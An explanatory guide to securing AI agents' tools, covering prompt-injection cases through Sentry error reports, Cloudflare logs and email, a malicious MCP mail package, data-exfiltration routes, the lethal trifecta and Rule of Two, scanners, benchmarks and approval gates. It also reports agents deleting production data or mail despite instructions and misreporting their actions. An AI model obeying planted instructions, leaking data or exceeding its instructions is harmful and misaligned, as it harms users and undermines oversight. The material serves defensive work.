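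OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reprints a 2025 email that appears to be from the same attack. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user made one particular request. The email is a dull note about a restructuring with a list of action items, and OpenAI says that filters for malicious text usually miss such attacks. Google advises users not to have an agent process mail from unverified sources, but this advice is hard to follow in a mailbox that strangers can write to. Copilot customers can exclude outside mail, but the assistant then can't answer questions about a supplier's offer.

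### The postmark-mcp package

A mail tool can also steal messages without any injected text. Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In 2025, somebody copied the code of its MCP server, which lets an agent send mail through Postmark, and published it on npm as `postmark-mcp`. The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the publisher's server.

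The security company Koi found the line after its scanner flagged a change in the package's behaviour. Koi contacted the publisher, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing copies kept running, so users had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a separate malware record, confirms the version and the method.

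It is unknown how many people, if any, had mail stolen. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending the publisher 3,000 to 15,000 messages a day, but this assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT gives about 1,643 downloads in total. Download counts don't show how many people used the package, and neither source names a victim. Some mail was probably stolen, because the code was live in a tool whose only purpose was to send mail.

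The tool's own code added the blind copy, so the model couldn't have detected it. A person approving each message might also have missed it, since approval screens usually show the values the model supplied. Pinning the package to an earlier version or using Postmark's official server would have kept the malicious line out. The official server also needs regular review, because Postmark expanded it from 4 tools to 24 in about a year.

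### Less obvious ways for data to leave

EchoLeak needed no send tool because loading an image can send data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening any web address sends that address to the site, and sites commonly log these requests. If an injected instruction makes the model put private text into the address, the site's owner can read it in the log.

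| Route | When the data leaves | What closes it | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | When the program displays the answer | Loading no images from outside | Answers without web pictures |
| Link in an answer | When the user clicks it | Showing links as plain text, or a warning with the full address | Extra steps to open a source |
| Link preview in a chat | When the chat service fetches the preview, before anyone clicks | Turning previews off for the agent's messages | Links without a title or picture |
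| Search query | When the agent searches | Checking queries for private data, or searching only internal sources | Some blocked or less precise searches |
| Comment on a public code project | When the agent posts it | A token that can't write to public projects | A person has to post the comments |

The risk from link previews is easy to miss because the chat service requests the linked page. PromptArmor found that people who used OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram were exposed to it by default. Willison (2024) had reported two years earlier that Slack lets the program posting a message turn off previews for that message.

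An agent can leak confidential information through search queries and public comments during ordinary work, without any attacker involved. An agent researching a contract might put the client's name and the price into a search engine. An agent repairing software may paste an error log containing a key into a public discussion, and the site may email the comment to subscribers before anyone can delete it.

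Blocking each route for leaking data separately leaves gaps, as the list of permitted domains did in EchoLeak. OpenAI's broader check, called Safe Url, tries to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. In Deep Research, the check covers searches as well as page visits. It leaves the agent more useful than blocking the web would, but OpenAI applies it in its own products, so developers building their own agents have to provide a similar check.

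### Limiting what an agent can send

The choice for an agent's mail tool depends on what the agent is for. Somebody who wants help with correspondence can let it write drafts and send them personally. An agent that reports to the same people every week doesn't need to choose recipients:

```python
RECIPIENTS = {
    "accounts": "accounts@example.com",
    "warehouse": "warehouse@example.com",
}

def send_report(recipient, text):
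    send_plain_text(to=RECIPIENTS[recipient],
                    subject="Weekly report", body=text)
```

The model can pick only one of two names and has no field for copies or attachments. Plain text also matters, because opening a formatted message could send data to an outsider through an image link. Drafts carry the same risk, since a mail program may display them with images. The function's token can still be used to message anyone, so the agent mustn't have a shell that can read the token.

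| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Mail leaving before a person has seen it | A careless reviewer, or a tool that changes the draft after the review | A person has to send every message, so nothing goes out overnight |
| Fixed recipients | Mail to outsiders | Wrong or confidential text sent to a colleague | The agent can't answer new customers |
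| Delayed sending | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Everything nobody checks | Slow replies, and no use for urgent messages |
| Separate accounts for reading and sending | Messages that appear to come from the owner | Private data, if one agent can use both accounts | Replies come from an unfamiliar address and may land in spam |

For personal mail, the best starting point is to let the agent draft messages but not send them, because a person usually wants to read a reply before it goes out anyway. With Microsoft's permissions, the mail service can enforce this restriction. In Gmail, the agent's tools have to enforce it, so it fails if the agent can use the same token outside those tools or if the supplier of the tool server adds a send tool.

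A less strict alternative to fixed recipients lets the agent write freely to known addresses but requires a person to approve messages to any others. One Gmail server listed on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, works this way. This approach suits an agent that mostly writes to colleagues, though a trusted address can be a mailing list with outside members.

Delaying outgoing email gives people time to stop a mistaken message, much as soft delete lets them recover a deleted file. The delay has to happen on a mail server that the agent can't control, and someone has to check the queue. Gmail's "undo send" lasts at most 30 seconds, which helps a person who has just pressed send but is too short when nobody is watching the agent.

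Giving an agent its own email account is most useful against impersonation. If the agent in OpenAI's test had been able to send only from an address marked as an assistant's, the chief executive would have had reason to check before accepting the resignation. This protection works only if the agent's browser stays signed out of the owner's mailbox, because otherwise the agent can send from there.

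## Working out and testing what the tools can do together

If an agent can read public product reviews, access a customer database and send email, a stranger may be able to write a review that makes the agent email him a customer's address. The tool that reads reviews can't leak anything by itself, and neither can the email tool if the agent has nothing private to send. Someone checking the tools one at a time could therefore easily approve all three.

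Safety checks that look at one step at a time have the same weakness. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes attacks by Elad Meged of the security company Novee on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the basic pattern, an agent reads a stranger's proposed code change, runs a command from it that looks safe, and posts the output publicly by default. Each decision is reasonable alone, but in Anthropic's case the combination leaked secrets.

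### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

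Willison argues that an agent with all three is easy to exploit, and that removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. A single product can have all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public bug reports that anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

Willison lists more than a dozen AI products that had this problem. Their makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Those fixes don't help people who combine tools from several suppliers, because no supplier controls the combination. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

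Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta's main example is an assistant that reads and answers someone's email. It has all three properties, and Meta suggests a way to remove each:

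| Property removed | Change to the email assistant | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | A friend forwards a stranger's message, or someone takes over the friend's account |
| B | It works in a test environment with no sensitive data | It can't help with the owner's real mail |
| C | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The person approves the draft without reading it |

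Property C is broader than Willison's third property because it also includes changing things. The Rule of Two therefore covers an injected instruction to delete a database, while the trifecta covers only data theft.

Meta lets an agent change properties during a session. For example, an agent can research something on the open web and then gain access to internal systems, but it must first permanently lose the ability to communicate. The loss has to be permanent because any instruction planted on a web page is still in the model's context. Starting a new session clears the context, but this doesn't help if the agent saved the planted text in a file or memory that the next session reads.

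Neither rule covers an agent's own destructive mistakes. A version of Meta's diagram described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair of properties "Safe". This is misleading because, in its text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the worst consequences of prompt injection and explicitly excludes agent mistakes and excessive privileges.

One of Meta's own examples is a coding agent that can access and change some production systems with as few human checks as possible. It satisfies the rule because Meta filters out untrusted text. But PocketOS lost its production database without any attacker, so filtering the agent's input would not have prevented the loss.

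An assessment therefore needs a separate column for actions that nobody can reverse, whether or not the agent reads anything from strangers.

### Counting the routes

Suppose a small shop gives an agent nine tools. Starting from the inventory, a reviewer marks what each one can do:

| Tool | Reads untrusted text | Reads private data | Can send data out | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_reviews` | Yes | | | |
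| `read_forum` | Yes | | | |
| `read_brochures` | Yes | | | |
| `read_email` | Yes | Yes | | |
| `read_contracts` | | Yes | | |
| `find_customer` | | Yes | | |
| `send_email` | | | Yes | Yes |
| `post_reply` | | | Yes | Yes |
| `delete_customer` | | | | Yes |

A route for stealing data needs a tool from each of the first three columns. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in a review that makes the agent, after reading it with `read_reviews`, look up a customer with `find_customer` and send the details out with `send_email`. A route can also use one tool more than once. An instruction in one email could make the agent use `read_email` again to find a password-reset message.

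There are four tools to choose from for the first step, three for the second and two for the third, so the number of routes is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Changing the set of tools changes the count:

| Set of tools | Untrusted | Private | Send | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original nine | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| Without `post_reply` | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Without `post_reply` or `send_email` | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
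| The original nine plus a shell | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| With the shell, but without the two senders | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

A shell with network access adds one to every column and can supply all three steps of a route by itself. If the agent has such a shell, removing both sending tools still leaves 20 routes.

Cutting the number of routes from 24 to 12 doesn't halve the risk, because an attacker who would have used the forum can use email instead. Counting routes is most useful for finding changes that remove every route and for noticing when a new tool opens one again.

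Even a zero can be wrong if the table is incomplete. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image link, so the program that displays an agent's answers may belong in the "send" column. Private data may also be in the agent's instructions or saved memory, in which case the agent doesn't need a tool to read it before an attacker can get it out.

`delete_customer` appears in none of the 24 routes, so removing it wouldn't change the count. But the agent could delete the wrong customer in a single call, without reading anything from a stranger. Every tool marked "yes" in the last column therefore needs its own protection, such as a backup, a delay or an approval.

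### Planted text in Sentry's error records

The first column is the easiest to get wrong, because text written by strangers can turn up in what looks like internal data. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) described an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website that uses Sentry usually has a key in its public code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Sentry considers the key safe to publish because it can submit reports but can't read them. But anyone who copies the key can report an error that never happened.

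Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains how the attack continues:

1. The attacker submits a false error report, with text formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
2. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors in Sentry.
3. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent follows the planted advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's permissions.

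A shell and a tool for reading error records are both ordinary tools for a coding agent. Without the shell or some other way to run code, the text planted in the error records might have led to a bad edit, but the agent couldn't have run the attacker's code itself. Tenet found that agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

The published numbers are easy to misread because they measure different things:

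| What the number counts | Number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a usable public key | At least 2,388 | A stranger could put text into their error records |
| Agents that acted on planted errors in Tenet's controlled tests | More than 100 | The text could lead an agent to run code |
| Organisations harmed by a real attacker | Unknown | Nothing yet about actual damage |

An exposed organisation is at risk only if one of its developers connects an agent to Sentry, the agent can run code, and nothing stops the command. HackRead's *Agentjacking* explains that the agents ran Tenet's own test code, although CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes several Fortune 500 companies as compromised. Malicious code would have put developers' keys and tokens at risk. HackRead counts more than 100 organisations, while Tenet's summary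 counts more than 100 agents.

Infosecurity Magazine reports an 85% success rate in Tenet's own tests on popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so the rate needs independent confirmation. The mechanism is easier to believe because it relies on Sentry accepting reports from anyone with the public key, as it is designed to do.

Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. According to HackRead, Sentry added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration, which an attacker could avoid by writing something else.

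In August, Tenet showed the same combination in other services. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack through Cloudflare, a company that filters and carries web traffic. When Cloudflare's firewall blocks a request to a customer's site, it records the request's text word for word, so an attacker can put an instruction in the log by sending it in a request that the firewall blocks. An agent that reviews the log and has permission to change the DNS records that direct the customer's web and email traffic may follow the instruction and send that traffic to the attacker. The attack worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code.

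The article's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable is much weaker. It appears to be based on the share of those companies that use the services, which is 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog, another monitoring service. A company can use a service without having an agent that reads its logs and can change the company's systems.

These cases suggest filling in the first column by asking who can write the text a tool returns, rather than whether the tool is internal. If customers can fill in their own name and delivery notes, then `find_customer`, which looked safe in the shop's table, also reads untrusted text. That raises the original count from 24 routes to 5 × 3 × 2 = 30.

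### Checking code and settings with Agent Audit

A table like the shop's depends on what a reviewer notices, but software can also look for some of the same problems. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a free scanner that reads an agent's Python code and MCP settings without running the agent.

In code, Agent Audit mainly looks for places where text from a user or model reaches a dangerous operation. Its test set includes calculator tools like this one:

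```python
@tool
def calculate(expression: str) -> str:
    return str(eval(expression))
```

The `@tool` label lets the model call the function, so the model could supply code for `eval` to run, as in the Semantic Kernel hotel finder. Agent Audit treats the parameter as untrusted and traces it through the function to `eval`.

Agent Audit then gives the warning a confidence score. A problem inside a tool function starts at 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function. Warnings that score at least 0.92 call for immediate action, those from 0.60 are probable problems, and those from 0.30 are for information. It hides anything lower.

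If the function appears to check its input first, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.2, which would lower it from 0.90 to 0.18 and hide the warning. It accepts `isinstance`, which tests a value's type, as one such check. Testing the type works if the function accepts only numbers, but confirming that `expression` is text doesn't make it safe to run, so from the description, Agent Audit could miss a real flaw.

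The scanner reads MCP settings as structured data. Suppose a developer has this entry:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/"],
      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "(a real password)" }
    }
  }
}
```

The "/" gives the server access to the whole disk, and the last line contains a password. Agent Audit has rules for both problems. Other rules flag servers from unverified sources, missing logins, missing sandboxes, and tools whose descriptions contain instructions to the model. The tool can also compare the settings with an earlier version.

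A separate command, `inspect`, connects to an MCP server and reads its list of tools without calling any of them. But starting a local server runs its code, so a reviewer should inspect an unknown server inside a sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms, all about safe MCP settings, so about one warning in eight was wrong. Two general code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively and raised no false alarms. However, Bandit's reported results add up to only 37 flaws, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

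The researchers built both the scanner and the test set, so the 95% detection rate probably overstates how well the scanner works. The general scanners were also unlikely to detect some samples, because they don't interpret MCP settings.

Agent Audit scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough to run after every change. But it follows data only within one function. If `calculate` passed the expression to a second function that called `eval`, the scanner could fail to trace it. It does only simple pattern matching on JavaScript and TypeScript, the languages of many MCP servers, and it can't determine whether a model would ever reach a flaw it finds.

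### Testing whether the agent can reach a flaw

AgentLens tries to remove warnings about flaws that nobody can reach, by attacking a running copy of the agent. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, describe the process:

1. AgentLens reads the agent's code and settings and draws a map of its parts, such as the model, the tools and the memory. Links show which part calls or passes data to which.
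2. It marks possible weaknesses on the map, using public records of known flaws and a scan by Claude Code. It also marks the agent's safeguards, such as input checks and approval prompts.
3. It traces paths from places where outside text can enter to operations that could do harm, such as running a command. It drops duplicate paths.
4. For each remaining path, a language model writes a realistic task of up to five messages, with a test attack in one of them. AgentLens runs the task on the agent with its normal safeguards on.
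5. It reports a flaw only if the harmful effect actually happens. Security experts then check the result.

Lv and colleagues applied this to five open-source coding agents:

| Agent | Marked weaknesses | Paths to test | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

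The number of marked weaknesses was a poor guide to the number of confirmed flaws. Goose had almost ten times as many weaknesses as Roo-Code, but only two more confirmed flaws. There were only 70 paths for 535 weaknesses partly because one path can contain several weaknesses and AgentLens keeps only one path from each set of similar ones.

The 26 paths without a confirmed flaw may still be unsafe, since a better attack might have worked. When the researchers repeated the last stages five times on Aider, AgentLens found seven flaws in most runs and eight in the best. Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents have, so the main test can't measure AgentLens's detection rate.

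Lv and colleagues tested AgentLens on 20 known flaws in one version of OpenClaw. It found 15 and raised no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it uses, found none or two of the 20 when it worked alone. AgentLens reports only flaws it can trigger, so the lack of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. This caution also led it to miss the other five flaws.

The researchers also ran Agent Audit on two agents. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 confirmed flaws and Agent Audit found none. One of Agent Audit's false alarms was about dummy keys in test files. On Aider, AgentLens found eight flaws, while Agent Audit found three and raised many false alarms. Lv and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but Agent Audit had scored 40 out of 42 on its makers' samples, and the contrast is still a good reason not to rely on that kind of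 score.

A confirmed flaw may also be less serious than it sounds. In the test that confirmed one flaw in Aider, a project's README file listed a cloud metadata address as a source of documentation. This is an internal address where a program on a rented server can often get temporary credentials. AgentLens, acting as the user, asked Aider to fetch the address. Aider asks for confirmation before it fetches a page, but it didn't check whether the address was internal. The test proves that this check was missing, but it is weaker evidence that a stranger could exploit the flaw, because the user's own messages told Aider to fetch the address.

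AgentLens took about 40 minutes per agent, so it is more practical to run before each release than after every small change. It also has to run on an isolated copy, because its successful attacks really do what they were written to do.

### Benchmarks of unsafe tool use

Agent Audit and AgentLens look for flaws in software. They don't measure how often a model misuses a tool that works as intended, such as `delete_customer`.

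ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure this. Building a realistic bank or mail system for every test is slow, so ToolEmu used GPT-4 to imitate the tools. When the agent called a tool to transfer money, GPT-4 read the tool's description and wrote a plausible result. GPT-4 also judged, under a separate prompt, whether the agent had done anything risky. The 144 test cases covered 36 sets of tools, and the simulated users were honest but often left out important details.

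Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the cases, by the automatic judge's count. Human reviewers concluded that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified would be real-world failures. Imitating tools therefore helps find dangers with little effort, but somebody has to confirm them on real tools.

OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark that Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues published in 2025, uses real tools inside isolated containers. The agent has a browser, a shell, files and a messaging system, and works through more than 350 tasks in eight categories of risk. Some users make innocent requests and others want something harmful. Simulated colleagues can message the agent too, so the benchmark can test cases where the user's request is harmless but a colleague pushes the agent towards something unsafe.

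Fixed rules check the results, such as whether the agent deleted a particular file, and a language model reviews the agent's actions for problems the rules would miss. Of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 51.2% of the tasks classed as safety-vulnerable, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 72.7%.

Those rates don't predict how often an office assistant will cause harm, because the researchers designed the tasks to provoke unsafe behaviour. The models are from early 2025 and now well out of date. A newer model may do much better on the same tasks, but a company would still learn little from that about its own tools and permissions. The approach of giving the agent real tools and fake data, then checking what changed, is still worth copying.

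### A trial with dummy data

A company can do this on a small scale before it connects an agent to anything real. The test agent should have the same framework, tools, permissions and approval settings as the planned agent, but its own accounts and no real credentials. Outgoing mail and web requests should go to a test server that records them without delivering them. Before the first run, someone should confirm from inside the environment that no traffic bypasses this server, since Anthropic's supposedly isolated tests turned out to have internet access.

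The testers then put a different fake secret in each private source. For the shop, the contracts could include a made-up project name, the customer database a made-up customer, and the mailbox a made-up password-reset code. If that customer's address turns up in an outgoing message, the testers know the agent got it through `find_customer`. The secrets should look ordinary, because a model may behave differently if it detects a test.

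The shop could run three kinds of test:

| Test | What the testers do | Where they look |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use the agent's own login, without the model, to try actions it should not have | The service's reply |
| Mistakes | Make honest but vague requests, such as "clear out the old customers" | The database before and after |
| Planted text | Put an instruction in a review, a forum post, a brochure or an email, then ask for ordinary work | The test server, for anything the agent sent |

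The permissions test is the quickest and gives the most conclusive result. If the database rejects a deletion made with the agent's login, it will reject the same request from the model, whatever the model has read. The other two tests depend on the model's behaviour, which varies from run to run, so the testers have to repeat them.

The planted instructions can be harmless, such as a request to include the fake customer's address in a reply. Testing each of the four untrusted sources separately shows which ones the agent will obey. The testers should look at every unexpected message or request, because a search for the exact fake secret will miss a copy that the agent shortened or encoded. They should judge the result from the database and the test server's records, since agents sometimes misreport what they did.

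A test with no failures is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has the same chance p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent, its chance of passing n runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row, and one that fails 3% of the time has about the same chance of passing 100. With a 3% failure rate, an agent that handled 50 such requests a day would fail 1.5 times a day on average.

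The calculation also assumes that real work resembles the test. Summer Yue's agent passed that kind of trial on a small test inbox before it deleted mail from her much larger real one. Dummy data should therefore be about as large and messy as the real data. A new model, tool or permission can change the result, so the company has to repeat the trial after each change.

Attackers also change their methods when something stops working. Anthropic fixed each flaw that Meged reported in its coding agent, and he used each fix to work out where to look next. Help Net Security quotes him saying that his last method got secrets out with "no outbound connection to an attacker, no writes, no logs". Testers who checked only those places would not have detected the leak.

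## Limiting which tool calls run

A reviewer who finds a dangerous tool, or a dangerous combination of tools, can limit it in several ways. For the small shop in the previous section, whose agent had nine tools, the choices might look like this:

| Limit | Example in the shop | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool out | No `delete_customer` | Neither a mistake nor an attacker can make the agent call it | A person has to delete customers |
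| Offer it only for some tasks | `send_email` only when the agent is answering customers | Other tasks can't misuse it | Somebody has to define the tasks, and unexpected work fails |
| Restrict its parameters | `send_email` accepts only three addresses | It works when nobody is watching | Unusual cases go to a person |
| Check each call against a policy | Email only an address that the user typed | The rule can take account of the user's request | Rules take work to write, and a bad rule blocks useful calls |
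| Ask a person | Somebody approves each email | A person may notice a problem that no rule covers | The agent waits, and people approve carelessly |

It makes sense to try these limits in the order of the table, because the first three don't depend on a person or program judging each call correctly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, instead of relying only on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards.

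### Leaving tools out, or offering them for some tasks

A shop that deletes two customers a month can leave `delete_customer` out of the agent's tools with very little inconvenience. This prevents the agent from deleting customers only if it has no other way to do so, such as a shell with the database's login.

Some tools are too useful to leave out but unnecessary for most tasks. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a developer can give a tool an `is_enabled` setting (`isEnabled` in the JavaScript version), which can be a function that decides for each run whether the model gets the tool. The function should decide before the agent reads any outside text, based on something the user did, such as clicking "Answer customers". If the model could add tools later, an instruction planted in that text could make it add `send_email`. OpenAI's tool search lets a model load tool descriptions as it needs them,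 so it saves space in the context but doesn't limit which tools the agent can use.

Having a model choose the tools for each task can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In *PACE*, a paper about a policy check for tool calls, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested a filter in which a model picks the tools before it reads any outside data. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, the filter cut the success rate of the worst attack from 19.5% to 6.5% with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. But the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 74.8% to 9.1%, probably because it often found out only partway through a task which tools it needed. A company whose agent does the same few jobs every day can choose the tools for each job by hand and avoid most of this loss.

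### Restricting parameters

An ordinary schema restricts a tool much less than the narrow parameters described earlier, such as fixed recipients for a mail function. By default, OpenAI's SDK rejects a call whose values don't fit the schema, but a schema that defines `to` as text accepts any address, and one that defines a refund as a number accepts a million dollars. To restrict these values, the developer has to list the permitted ones or set a maximum.

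The SDK also has input guardrails, which are code that runs before a tool and can reject the call. For example, a guardrail could reject refunds above $50 so that the shop's staff handle them instead. It should also limit the day's total, or the agent could make twenty refunds of $50.

### Why instructions in the prompt are not on the list

Telling the model "never delete customers" changes how likely it is to request a deletion, but the framework will still run the call if the model requests it. Replit's agent could therefore change a live database during a code freeze, and Summer Yue's agent could delete mail after she had told it to wait.

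The effect of such instructions also varies a lot. Li and colleagues tested an instruction to ignore commands in outside text, again with GPT-5.6 Luna. It cut the worst attack's success rate from 97.5% to 27.5% on PASB, a benchmark for personal assistants. But on ASB, a more general benchmark, the success rate of an attack that combined several methods rose from 72.8% to 83.8%.

Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce the time a model wastes on calls that the framework will reject. But anyone assessing the system should assume that the model may not follow them.

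### How approval gates work

An approval gate stops a tool call until a person allows it. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the developer turns this on for each tool with `needs_approval` (`needsApproval` in JavaScript):

```python
@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
def delete_customer(customer_id: int) -> str:
    return remove_from_database(customer_id)

result = await Runner.run(agent, "Delete the duplicate entry for Ana Ruiz")
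while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    for call in result.interruptions:
        if person_agrees(call):
            state.approve(call)
        else:
            state.reject(call)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
```

When the model issues the deletion call, the SDK pauses the run before the function executes and returns the call to the developer's program. The program prompts a person for a decision, records it and resumes the run from its saved state. The person can answer hours later, but the customer may have placed a new order by then.

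The developer has to write `person_agrees`, and that function must show reviewers enough detail to judge the call. A reviewer who sees only "Delete customer 4817?" can't tell if it's the wrong customer, but might if the function also showed a name, an address and the date of the last order. The SDK's computer-control tool needs particular care because one call can contain several clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI advises developers to read the whole list of actions when it is present, since an approval screen written for the older format looks for a single action.

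The SDK can also require approval before one agent starts another, but this leaves a similar gap. The reviewer sees only the task, because the sub-agent hasn't chosen any tool calls yet, so the sub-agent's dangerous tools need their own approval requirements.

The Strands Agents SDK prompts for approval only where a developer has turned this on. The older Strands community tools prompt by default, but setting the environment variable `BYPASS_TOOL_CONSENT` to "true" turns off all their prompts. Strands Agents suggests this setting for test environments and unattended automation, and urges caution in production. A developer who sets it for a test can easily carry it into production with the rest of the configuration. The variable can be set in the machine's settings or in the agent's own code, so a reviewer has to check both.

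Strands also has a tool called `handoff_to_user`, which pauses the agent to ask the user something or ends the run. The model decides when to call it, so the tool isn't an approval gate. A model that has misunderstood its task, or is following a planted instruction, may go ahead without asking.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Coding agents make so many tool calls that their makers offer several levels of approval. Claude Code's main modes are these:

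| Mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Manual approval | Claude Code asks before it runs commands or changes files |
| Accept edits | It changes files in the project without asking, but still asks about most commands |
| Plan | It reads and investigates, then proposes a plan for the user to approve before it changes anything |
| Auto | An automatic classifier checks actions and blocks those that look dangerous |
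| Skip permissions | Everything runs without a prompt |

Users can add rules that always allow or deny particular calls. A sample configuration from Inventive HQ, a technology website, allows `npm run test` and denies `curl`, `rm -rf` and reading `.env` files. The rules reduce the number of approval prompts, but an agent that can edit the project's test script can still run a forbidden command through `npm run test`.

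Anthropic built Claude Code's auto mode because of approval fatigue, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention. Before auto mode, users who wanted fewer prompts could set up a sandbox or use `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August 2026, but Enterprise customers and developers using Anthropic's API still have to turn it on.

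### How well people review tool calls

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't proof that users are careless.

In a test with commands known to be dangerous, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), according to Hyrax, a website that analysed the change. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

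Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, and Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. This is plausible, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. Asking a person to approve a whole plan once may still use their attention better than asking them to approve each of its fifty steps, provided that something stops the agent from departing from the plan.

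Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic developed the classifier and benefits from the result, so an independent test would help. A catch rate also means little without the number of harmless commands blocked. The 13.6% figure for human reviewers is harder to dismiss, because most dangerous commands would still run even after a generous correction.

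*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, warned that the classifier might allow a risky action if the user's intent was ambiguous or if it lacked context about the environment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a volume ID that didn't show whether the volume held test data or real bookings, and a classifier could have had the same difficulty. Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. If the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier blocks, Claude Code eventually asks the user.

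A sandbox also reduces permission prompts, by making some commands safe enough to run without asking. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandboxing that Anthropic added to Claude Code. Inventive HQ cites Anthropic's own figure of 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use, which doesn't measure accidents. The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns in its documentation that file tools, MCP servers and hooks still run directly on the host, so the sandbox would not cover an MCP tool that deletes cloud servers.

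### An invented example of approval fatigue

Suppose that an agent makes 200 tool calls a day, that 1 in 1,000 is destructive, and that a person reviews every call and refuses 80% of the destructive ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any agent:

- 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 destructive calls a day, or one every five days
- 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 a day that get through, or about one every 25 days

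In those 25 days, the reviewer reads 5,000 requests in order to refuse four. Using the catch rates from the Claude Code test in place of 80% gives a sense of how much depends on the reviewer:

| Destructive calls refused | Average time between destructive calls that run |
|---|---|
| None | 5 days |
| 13.6%, as the human testers did | About 6 days |
| 80%, the invented reviewer | 25 days |
| 89%, as the classifier did | About 45 days |

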